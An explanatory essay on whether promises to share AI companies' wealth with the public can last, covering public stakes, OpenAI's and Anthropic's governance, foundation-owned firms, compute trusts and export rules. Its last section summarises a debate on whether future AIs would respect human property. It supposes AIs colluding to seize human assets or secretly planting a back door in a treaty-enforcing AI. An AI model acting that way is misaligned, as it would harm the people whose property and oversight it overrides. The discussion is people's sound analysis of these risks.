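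The American government already takes 21% of these companies' taxable profits through the corporate income tax. A 5% public stake in after-tax profits would be worth about the same as raising the rate to 25%, and a 50% stake about the same as raising it to 60.5%, if the companies paid out all their profits. The tax has lasted since 1909, through two world wars, but the public's share of profits has been unreliable, because the top rate started at 1%, peaked at 52.8% in the late 1960s and has been 21% since 2018.

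Public ownership of shares has two advantages over a tax. The public gains when a company's value rises, even before the company reports any profit, and a company that moves its profits to another country still owes dividends to all its shareholders alike. Voting shares also give the public a say in how the company uses its technology.

Supporters of a large stake argue that the public has earned it by producing the work that companies used to train their models and by funding decades of research. Norway shows that a high public share needn't drive out private investment. The state owns 67% of Equinor, its main oil company, taxes profits from oil production at 78%, and still attracts private oil companies. But unlike Norway's oil, AI researchers and some of the computing power can move abroad.

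Investors would also worry that the government might take shares again. If a state takes half the existing shares once and then stops, people who build the next data centre lose nothing, but they may still expect the state to take half of theirs. An investor who expects to lose half of a project that costs $100 billion needs it to be worth $200 billion to break even. This is the problem of time inconsistency again, except that here people doubt the state's promises.

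The Constitution's requirement of just compensation might stop Congress from taking the shares without paying for them. If the government paid the market price for half of Anthropic, it would spend about $750 billion and receive shares worth the same amount. The public would gain only if the shares then returned more than the interest on the money borrowed to buy them. A tax that companies pay in new shares would transfer much more to the public, but the companies would challenge it in court, and the result is hard to predict.

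Governments can also get shares by agreement. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of just under 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised. No citizen gained an individual claim on those shares, and a later government can sell them and spend the money.

Sweden tried a more gradual approach. In the 1970s the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to funds for employees. If profits were 10% of a company's value, the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. Business owners fought the plan, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version, which started in 1984 and used taxes to buy shares on the market. A new government abolished the funds after the 1991 election and put much of the money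 into research foundations. The funds paid nothing directly to voters, so few people had a personal reason to defend them. Alaska's dividend, which goes directly to residents, has lasted longer, although the state has cut it.

A government that owned half of an AI company would also have to regulate it. Safety rules that delayed a product would cost the treasury money, and officials might protect the companies they own from new competitors. Holding non-voting shares through an independent fund could reduce this conflict of interest, but the public would give up the influence that makes ownership attractive to some supporters. A small stake, like the one OpenAI reportedly offered, would give the government little control but still some reason to want the company's shares to rise.

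### Pledges as insurance

The contrast between 5% and 50% explains part of the appeal of voluntary pledges. Zuckerman's suggestion that the companies may want insurance against regulation also applies to public ownership. Suppose a company's owners think there is a 20% chance that the government will take half the company without payment. On average, they expect to keep 90% of it. If they give 5% to the public, they come out ahead as long as the gift lowers the chance of seizure to about 10% or less:

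0.95 × (1 − 0.5q) > 0.90, so q < 10.5%,

where q is the chance of seizure after the gift.

Critics see this as a reason to refuse the gift, since it may persuade voters to settle for a tenth of what they could have had. Defenders can reply that a law to take half may never pass, while shares already handed over are worth something. Both risks are real, so a public body that accepts a small stake should not give up any right to future taxes or regulation in return.

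Insurance is a weak basis for a promise that has to last for centuries, because a company can end its discretionary additions and revocable pledges once it no longer fears something worse. It also protects the company poorly, since a president who accepts 5% today can't prevent a later Congress from demanding 50%.

### Sharing with other countries

A fund for Americans would leave out about 96% of the world's people. O'Keefe and colleagues preferred global giving partly because taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. Many poorer countries could lose export jobs to AI without having any AI company to tax.

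In a 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Claire Dennis and colleagues set out three ways to share AI's benefits internationally. Rich countries and companies can share the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power, data and training. They can also give access to finished AI systems or share the money AI earns. Dennis and colleagues considered three reasons for sharing: economic development, the wish of poorer countries to control their own technology, and the diplomatic aims of the countries that share.

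The form the benefit takes affects how easily someone can break the promise. An AI company can switch off access to its system in a moment, and a government can order it to. The sender can't take back money it has already paid, though the receiving government may waste it. Skills and equipment also stay in the receiving country, but equipment goes out of date within a few years. Promises that serve the sender's diplomacy are at risk whenever that diplomacy changes, which may be after the next election.

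International law already contains a formula that resembles the Windfall Clause. Under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, a country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore pays nothing for the first five years, then 1% of the value of production in the sixth year. The rate then rises by one percentage point a year to 7%. An international authority is meant to share the money among member states, with particular regard to the poorest. Countries agreed to this while such production was still a distant prospect, as O'Keefe and colleagues recommend for AI. But more than forty years later the rule has had no real test, and the United States has never joined the convention.

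Foreign aid has a longer record. In 1970 the United Nations adopted a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income. The target still stands, but only four members of the main donors' group met it in 2024, and the average was 0.33%, less than half the target. A government's promise to share AI's benefits with foreigners would face the same difficulty, because foreigners can't vote out a government that breaks it.

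The table applies the same questions to each promise. The answers for the public stakes and the treaty depend on terms that nobody has agreed on yet.

| Promise | Who owes | Who holds the assets | Who can amend it | Who can sue | If the company is sold or fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (proposed) | The company that signs | The company, until it pays | The company and the distributor together | The distributor, and other signatories if the contract says so | A merged company still owes, but a buyer of the assets may not. A failed company has no windfall to share |
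| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | A company that Anthropic owns | Anthropic's board | Probably nobody on the public's behalf | A buyer could cancel the shares. If Anthropic fails, they are worthless |
| Founders' 80% pledges | Each founder | Each founder | Each founder | Nobody | A founder could give the sale proceeds instead. If Anthropic fails, little is left to give |
| Staff donations and matching | Employees and Anthropic | Employees and Anthropic, then charities or donor-advised funds | Anthropic, within the plan's terms | Probably employees, under the plan | Shares already given receive the sale price. Unpaid matches depend on the buyer or the bankruptcy court |
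| OpenAI's reported offer of 1% to 5% | OpenAI | A fund for the American public | OpenAI until it signs, then both sides | The government, once there is a contract | The fund receives its part of the sale price, or nothing if OpenAI fails |
| Sanders's 50% stake | The major AI companies, by law | A public fund | Congress | The government, and citizens only if the law lets them | The fund receives half the sale price, or loses its stake in any company that fails |
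| International sharing by treaty | The governments that join | National governments or an international body | The member governments, any of which may be able to leave | Other members, if the treaty provides a court | Governments still owe, but may have less AI income to share |

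## Charters and trusts that govern AI companies

Anthropic's board decides whether the company's public fund grows, when it pays out and who gets the money. The fund's prospects over a century therefore depend on who chooses the directors and who can change the rules for choosing them.

### What a charter can bind

A company's legally binding charter is its certificate of incorporation, which it files with a state. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, changing the certificate normally requires a board proposal and then a majority of the stockholders' votes. The certificate can require more, such as a two-thirds vote or the consent of a particular class of stockholder. These rules don't protect a mission statement on a website, even if the company calls it a charter.

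A public benefit corporation names a public purpose in its certificate, but under Delaware law only stockholders can sue the directors for failing to balance that purpose against other interests. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A charity could gain the right to sue Anthropic's directors by buying $2 million of its stock, about 24,000 shares at the offer price. It would probably lose, because the law allows almost any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably strike. A company can also drop its public benefit status. This used to take two-thirds of the votes, but in 2020 Delaware lowered the requirement to an ordinary majority.

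Special classes of shares separate voting rights from claims on profits. For example, a single share with no claim on profits can carry the right to choose directors, while the millions of shares entitled to profits have no vote.

Anthropic gave a voting share to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a purpose trust. Most private trusts need beneficiaries who can sue the trustees, but a purpose trust has an aim instead, and Delaware lets it last indefinitely. Someone else must therefore enforce it. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote in 2023 that the company could do so, as could groups of stockholders with large, long-standing holdings. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, an online analysis of an earlier version of the charter, criticised this arrangement as vague and open to abuse. The objection is sound, because the trust exists partly to restrain the company and its investors, and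 the public has no right to enforce it.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In April 2018 it published the OpenAI Charter, in which it promised to use any influence it gained over highly capable AI for the benefit of all, and said its main duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building such AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and help it. The Charter was a statement of policy that gave nobody outside OpenAI a clear right to sue.

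In March 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a company under its control to raise money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. This arrangement came closer to a Windfall Clause than that of any other leading AI company, because the public's share would have grown with the size of the windfall and the limit was in the investors' contracts.

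The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap, which had been fixed, would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that pace, a limit of 100 times the investment becomes more than 3,800 times after twenty years. An investment that was below the cap in 2025 and grew by less than 20% a year afterwards would never reach it.

The nonprofit's control over the company was also weaker than it looked. On 17 November 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor (Fortune, 2026). Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. According to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety. The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but the company was worth little without its staff,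 and many employees owned stakes whose value depended on keeping investors happy.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have left the nonprofit with shares but no control. Former employees, law professors and AI researchers objected in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. That October it turned the company into a public benefit corporation and abolished the cap. In place of its claim on the excess profits, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It will get more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

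Altman said the cap had suited a world in which one company might dominate AI, but not one with several strong competitors. OpenAI also needed huge sums, and investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made part of its funding conditional on the change. Critics replied that the public had lost its claim on the kind of fortune the cap was meant to capture.

The table shows what was at stake, using an invented figure. Suppose investors and staff could have received $1 trillion in total before reaching their caps. (It leaves out the foundation's right to extra shares.)

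| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The cap is worth more to the nonprofit than the shares only if the company is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. If there is a 90% chance that the company is worth $1 trillion and a 10% chance that it is worth $20 trillion, the cap is worth $1.9 trillion on average and the shares about $0.75 trillion, but there is a 90% chance that the cap pays nothing.

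The shares are a sensible choice for a charity that wants to fund medical research soon. But the cap on investors' returns was the better promise for people who would need an income if AI replaced their wages, because it would have paid the most in that case. OpenAI might not have kept the promise, though, since it had already agreed to loosen the cap years before any investor's returns approached it.

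### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general allowed the restructuring on conditions. The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety standards. Delaware's conditions also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not the stockholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions.

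These terms are stronger than those a public benefit corporation normally accepts, and a public official can enforce them. But they concern safety far more than money. They don't require the company to pay a dividend, and the foundation's 26% stake will shrink as the company issues new shares.

Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did. But she pointed out that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this problem by having Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serve only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, also serves only on that board, though he can observe the company's board without a vote. In ordinary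 cases, the chief executive still decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

### What the Musk verdict decided

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He accused them of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich themselves. Donors can rarely enforce the purpose of a gift, so it was unusual for the case to reach trial.

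On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026).

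Musk had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim. The news site devtake gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022 for the different claims. Musk lost because the jury thought the harm he complained of had happened before those dates. The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to the public. It also didn't decide whether Microsoft had helped in a breach, or whether Musk's own conduct should bar the suit, as OpenAI argued, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, Fortune (2026) reported.

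This kind of time limit on lawsuits works better for a broken contract than for a gradual change in purpose. OpenAI moved away from its original structure in steps, in 2019, 2023 and 2025. Someone who sued after the first step might not have been able to show harm yet, but by the last step the time limit might have been running for years. A person born in 2090 could never sue in time over a change made in 2060. California's attorney general has ten years to bring this kind of case, which helps, but a promise meant to last for centuries needs an enforcer who monitors it continuously.

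### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until the company prepared to sell shares to the public, a change that The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported beforehand. The founders now jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. The ordinary Class A shares carry the other 49.9%.

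Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the founders choose three directors through the general vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four, one of whom needs further approval. Amazon and Google each own more than 13% of the company, but their shares are non-voting. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which give them votes on a few protected matters but no money. Anyone who leaves for a competitor loses these shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

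Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to pay more to the public than its managers want to pay. The trustees can't order it, because the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But they can replace their four directors with people who agree with them, and those four can outvote the other three and instruct the chief executive. The founders can't remove those directors, but Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

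| Decision | Who makes it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily management, including model releases | Chief executive and managers | The board |
| Payments from the public fund | The board | The trust, by replacing its directors |
| Four of the seven directors | The trust | Founders and employees together |
| The other three directors | The founders' share | Nobody, while that share exists |
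| New trustees | The sitting trustees | Founders and employees together |

The trustees may avoid a confrontation if they know that the founders and employees can change the trust. Anthropic's employees own a lot of its stock, so they could side against the trustees over money, as OpenAI's staff sided against its board in 2023. At Anthropic, the employees' power would be written into the company's governing documents.

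An override does have a respectable purpose, because without one, five unelected people could ruin a company and stay in office. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company's lawyers described as a failsafe an earlier version that let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried, a critic of the independent board that Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, complained in a quote published by Fortune that its members "couldn't easily be removed" whatever damage they did to Unilever. Even so, that board had less power than its critics feared. When it stopped sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there.

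Vacancies can weaken the trust without any amendment. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, so the trust had no majority while the seat was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive broke ties at the time.

### When the founders are gone

If most of Anthropic's founders can't agree on a vote, their share is split in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Their share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders are mostly in their thirties and forties, so their share will almost certainly have lapsed by 2126, and Mowshowitz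 expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust therefore matters more than the founders over the next two centuries.

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic went public. The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, described this arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

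Yearly terms make a trust that picks its own members riskier. If a majority of three can decline to reappoint the other trustees, it can remake the whole trust within a year, and the new members would choose their own successors. Giving each trustee a single nine-year term, with the terms ending in different years, would make such a takeover much slower. The trust could still drift from its purpose over generations, but gradually enough that outsiders could notice early.

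Outsiders had little chance to judge any of this until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published the trust agreement with its filing, about three years after it first described the trust publicly. Four days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described a powerful trust with undisclosed terms.

### Companies that foundations own

Northern Europe has a much older version of this arrangement. In 1876 the brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation to support science, and he left it his brewery when he died. The foundation's charter later required it to own more than half of the company's shares, which limited how much Carlsberg could raise by issuing new ones. In 2007, when the company was about to make a very large acquisition, the foundation changed its charter to require only a quarter of the shares and a majority of the votes.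 It still controls the brewery and funds science, but it receives a much smaller share of the profits than the old rule guaranteed.

The physicist Ernst Abbe created the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 and gave it his stake in the optics company. Its statute of 1896 promised employees benefits that were rare at the time, including paid holidays and pensions, and barred the foundation from selling the business. After the Second World War, the Soviet occupiers of eastern Germany dismantled much of the factory in Jena. The authorities there expropriated it in 1948, and no clause in the statute could have stopped them. The foundation survived because American troops had moved dozens of managers and scientists to western Germany in 1945, and they started again there.

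The Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose oldest part dates from the 1920s, holds about 28% of the shares and about 77% of the votes in the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, one of Europe's largest companies. The foundation used its voting power in 2025, when the company's chair and six other directors left after a disagreement over how quickly to change the board, and the foundation's own chair took over.

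The Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania shows that such stability may harm the people a trust is meant to help. Milton Hershey gave it his chocolate company's stock in 1918 to support a school for orphans. In 2002 the trustees decided to sell the company and diversify the trust's investments, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale temporarily, and the trustees gave up. The company stayed independent, which was good for the town, but the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that losing the sale cost the children's trust about $850 million.

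These four are famous because they lasted, so we can't use them to estimate a survival rate. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Steen Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence from Danish company data. Denmark has roughly 1,300 foundations that own or run businesses, including some of the country's largest companies. In the study, a foundation-owned company had about a 60% chance of surviving for forty years, compared with about 10% for other companies. If the failure rate is constant over time, those figures imply rates of 1.3% and 5.8% a year. Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. They don't seem to be less profitable, since an earlier study by Thomsen of Denmark's 300 largest companies between 1982 and 1992 found that the foundation-owned ones performed no worse than the rest.

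Selection could explain much of the gap in survival. Founders usually hand a company to a foundation late in life, after it has succeeded, while most ordinary companies that fail do so young. Suppose every company, whoever owns it, has a 9% annual hazard of failing for its first twenty years and 2.5% after that. Then 10% of all companies reach the age of forty, compared with 61% of those that had already survived for twenty years when a foundation took them over. These figures match the Danish ones, even though the example assumes that foundations have no effect on survival.

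Comparing companies of the same age and size would remove only part of this bias, because founders know things about their companies that don't appear in the accounts, and they probably don't create a foundation for one they expect to fail. Still, some of the advantage is likely to be real, because a foundation with most of the votes can refuse a takeover, and takeovers end many healthy companies.

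Even if the whole effect is real, it is too small to make a company likely to last for centuries. A company with a 1.3% risk of not surviving each year has a 28% chance of lasting one century and an 8% chance of lasting two. A foundation can outlast its company only if it is free to own other assets, which Abbe's statute made difficult and Pennsylvania's attorney general prevented.

### How much of this protection AI companies have

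| Controlling body | Its part of the company's shares | Its power over the board | Who stands in the way of a change to its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsberg Foundation | about 30% | Majority of votes | Danish authorities |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | about 28% | Majority of votes | Danish authorities |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints every director | Two state attorneys general |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | none | Elects four of seven directors | Trustees, founders and employees, in various combinations |

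On paper, OpenAI comes close to the Danish model. Its foundation has a large stake in the company and full power over the company's board, and public officials supervise the foundation. The main difference is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Thomsen and the law professor Henry Hansmann found that Danish foundation-owned companies did better when the foundation's board kept some distance from the company's managers. Directors who sit on both boards have little distance, and they would have to oversee themselves.

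Anthropic's trust is further from the model because it owns no part of the profits. This keeps the trustees from thinking like investors, but the trust could also do its job well for 200 years and never have any money to give away. The money is in the public fund, which the board controls. In Denmark, the foundation that votes the shares also receives the dividends and has a legal duty to spend them on its purpose.

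Neither AI company's finances resemble those of the old foundation-owned firms, which grew slowly, borrowed little and could turn investors away. According to Zinner, Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Carlsberg's foundation loosened its founder's rule to pay for one acquisition, and OpenAI gave up its cap because investors disliked it. Investors will repeatedly ask a company that has to keep raising money on this scale to loosen or drop such limits, and agreeing once is enough to weaken or end them.

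Giving the public fund an independent owner would also bring Anthropic much closer to the Danish model. A foundation in that role would own nearly 5% of the company, a far smaller stake than the Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations hold in theirs, but it would have its own income whenever Anthropic paid a dividend. If its charter allowed it to sell some of the shares, the foundation could outlive the company.

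## Computing power held in trust, and who enforces claims when AI does the work

Even when a foundation is well run, people depend on it to pay them. They could instead hold a more direct claim on AI's wealth. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the options by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces the income. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that could do almost any job.

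With a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash, and people influence AI companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A state fund gives people a little more control, because the state also votes as a shareholder and collects dividends even if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, each person owns shares, so the votes and dividends don't pass through the government. People would have the most control if they each owned some of the computing equipment, fitted with a "kill switch" that let them redirect it, shut it down or destroy it.

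| What a person holds | What it protects against | Main danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A promised income | Losing a job, or investing badly | A later government cuts it |
| A share in a state fund | A company that moves abroad to avoid tax | The government spends the dividends on something else |
| Personal shares | A government that diverts the income | The owner sells them, or the state taxes or seizes them |
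| Equipment with a kill switch | Someone who ignores legal ownership | Accidents, hackers and blackmail |

Trammell and Ho offer the kill switch as an illustration and admit it could be extremely dangerous. They compare it to a strike. Workers can stop production today, but they lose that power once robots do all the work, and a switch would restore some of it. The threat is believable because someone who has already lost a machine loses nothing more by destroying it. But whoever maintains the machine might be able to remove the switch with a software update.

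If shares are safer than a promised income, the state could hand them out or leave people to buy them with their basic income. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state might hand them out. People who grew up relying on wages may save too little, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. Wide ownership may also protect everyone, including people who own nothing, from a few owners with too much power. Russia's vouchers suggest that saving too little is a serious problem.

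### Chips wear out

A compute trust would hold computing capacity, or a claim on it, for a stated group of people. On a podcast in May 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI wondered whether the future might hold a related idea, "universal basic compute". Under it, "everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute" (GPT-7 was a hypothetical future model), according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot noted that Altman gave no further detail. In 2026 he spoke of "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted in Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*.

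These remarks don't specify who would own the machines, who would pay to replace them or who could sue if the slice shrank. None of the better-known plans for sharing AI's wealth specifies these details for a compute trust either.

Replacing the chips is the hardest part. Suppose a trust owns AI chips worth $10 billion, which make up 1% of the world's computing capacity (all figures are invented). Each year one chip in five fails or stops being worth running, so a chip lasts about five years on average. The world's capacity grows by 50% a year, new capacity gets 30% cheaper each year, and investors in chips earn 10% a year. By the end of the first year, the trust's original chips are worth $10 billion × 0.8 × 0.7, or $5.6 billion. The year's rent, after electricity and other running costs, has to cover the $4.4 billion loss and a $1 billion return, so it comes to $5.4 billion.

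| The trust's rule | Paid out in year 1 | Paid out in year 10 | Share of world capacity after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay out all the rent | $5.4 billion | $29 million | 0.002% |
| Replace only the chips that wear out | $4.0 billion | $160 million | 0.02% |
| Buy enough chips to keep a 1% share | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion | 1% |

A trust that buys no new chips loses 89% of its capacity within a decade, and what remains is nearly worthless because computing has become so cheap. To keep its share of computing power, the trust has to spend nine-tenths of its rent on new chips. The people alive at the start could get more than ten times as much in the first year by voting to stop these purchases. Compared with buying no chips, continuing to buy them pays more each year from the fifth year on, but takes about seventeen years to pay more in total. The rule requiring the purchases would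 therefore need strong protection. The trust would also need its own income from the start, because trustees who rely on yearly donations to buy chips have only a promise that someone will donate.

If the trust instead holds a right to 1% of a company's future capacity, its holdings don't run down, because the company buys the new chips. But this right is only a promise to provide capacity, and the company could avoid it by using an affiliate, as it could with the Windfall Clause. If the trust owns machines, a court can enforce its title to them, but they will soon be scrap. Ordinary shares in the company partly avoid both problems, because shareholders have a stake in whatever the company buys next.

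It is also unclear why people would want computing power instead of money. Most would sell their slice, so their income would depend on the rental price of chips. A slice would be worth more than cash only if AI were rationed or if companies refused to sell it to some people. There are few sellers. *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. A trust would probably have to keep its chips in a building owned by one of these companies, which could switch them off.

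### When a government cuts off users abroad

Governments can also cut off computing power. On 19 November 2026 the United States brought in a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The Commerce Department's export control bureau said the rule was meant to stop foreign users from getting around existing limits by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026).

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together towards that threshold. The rule also covers chips already abroad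 if they change hands or their owner starts using them for such customers. Data centres that already served these customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

This is a licence requirement rather than a flat ban, and it applies to companies rather than individuals. But a government could use the same power against a trust that promised computing to everyone on earth. Holding the chips in several countries wouldn't help much, because the American rules apply to the chips wherever they are. A count of expropriations wouldn't include the loss, since the beneficiaries would still own everything they owned before.

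Export policy also changes too quickly for a long promise to allow for. The previous administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025. Its successor announced in May that it would not enforce the system, and formally rescinded most of it in the November 2026 rule. Money crosses borders more easily than computing power, but it isn't safe either. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

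### When a state no longer needs workers

In many of the cases where promises lasted, somebody with power needed the people who held the claim. Britain's government needed lenders, and Alaska's politicians need votes. Trammell and Ho describe a broader version of this argument, in which democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because factories brought literate workers together in cities, where they could organise. If robots do all the work, a government loses little when its citizens strike, so their claims may become less secure.

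Taxes are another reason for rulers to care about workers. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, point out that rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. If the owners of capital receive a share α of national income, a tax on wages at rate τ raises

τ(1 − α)

of national income. A 30% tax raises 18% of national income when α is 40%, but only 1.5% when α is 95%.

Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue with taxes on consumption. If AI systems later became independent and used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, the government would have to tax their capital directly. Taxing more now would leave less capital to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. So governments needn't run out of money. But a government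 that gets most of its revenue from a few owners of AI will listen to those owners and may worry less about everyone else.

Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country already pays large sums to people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly. Taxpayers keep the system going by funding courts that punish anyone who cheats, and in principle such an arrangement could last indefinitely.

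Kuwait and Qatar are better evidence than pensions that people can keep an income without much bargaining power, because the elderly vote and most taxpayers expect to be old one day. Oil pays for the Kuwaiti and Qatari governments, which need little tax from their citizens, yet citizens have received generous benefits for decades. The ruling families largely decide how generous those benefits are, and the migrants who do most of the work get far less. Both states are also rich and have few citizens to support, so the same may not hold elsewhere.

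The historical rates are still of some use, but they probably make a promise look more durable than it is when its recipients have nothing to offer in return. Those people would be more like the English poor who had relied on the monasteries, or the future Chadians whose fund disappeared as soon as the president needed money, than like Britain's bondholders.

### Would AIs respect human property?

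If AI systems come to act on their own account, they could also threaten human claims. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes an unusual defence, which is to let AIs own property. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. The proposal covers future AIs with lasting goals, not current models. These future AIs could refuse work, earn wages, and own shares or land. People could no longer own AIs, but they could own land, data centres and companies, and live off the income without working.

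Assadi's argument begins with why owners leave one another's property alone. Assadi estimates that property in Alaska, excluding federal property, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution and take it, but then everyone else would fear being next, and people would stop working and investing. After the Bolsheviks seized Russia's factories and requisitioned its grain, industrial output fell by about 80%, although a civil war was also under way.

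Next, Assadi supposes that AIs would have the same fear. A working AI with savings can expect newer models to replace it. If AIs agree that those who work may take from those who don't, its savings will be at risk once it is obsolete.

This requires many AIs, none able to defeat all the others, because a single AI that could take everything would have nobody to fear. In an essay last edited in January 2026, Assadi put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace, at only 5 to 10%. If the chance is much higher, the whole argument is much weaker.

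AIs must also be unable to cooperate well enough to rob humans and still trust one another. Assadi expects them to cooperate better than people do, but still to hide information and break agreements. For example, they might jointly build an AI to enforce a treaty, but one side could secretly give it a back door.

Finally, AIs must not see themselves as one side and humans as the other. Assadi thinks this depends on how AIs enter the economy. If they join it gradually, in companies that also employ people, most disputes will have humans and AIs on both sides. Treating AIs as slaves would unite them against their owners.

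Assadi's hardest case is Tasmania, where British colonists killed many of the island's people in the early nineteenth century and removed most of the survivors. Assadi accepts that seizing everything may have been rational for the colonists, and thinks something similar is more likely if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*), proposed a simpler dividing line, in which AIs could take from everyone who produces nothing and leave everyone else alone. Assadi replied that most AIs would expect to end up producing nothing themselves. Filan then imagined a group of AIs so capable that they would never become obsolete. Assadi thought even they would hesitate, because the weaker AIs they relied on might demand higher wages, or destroy their own computers before anyone could take them.

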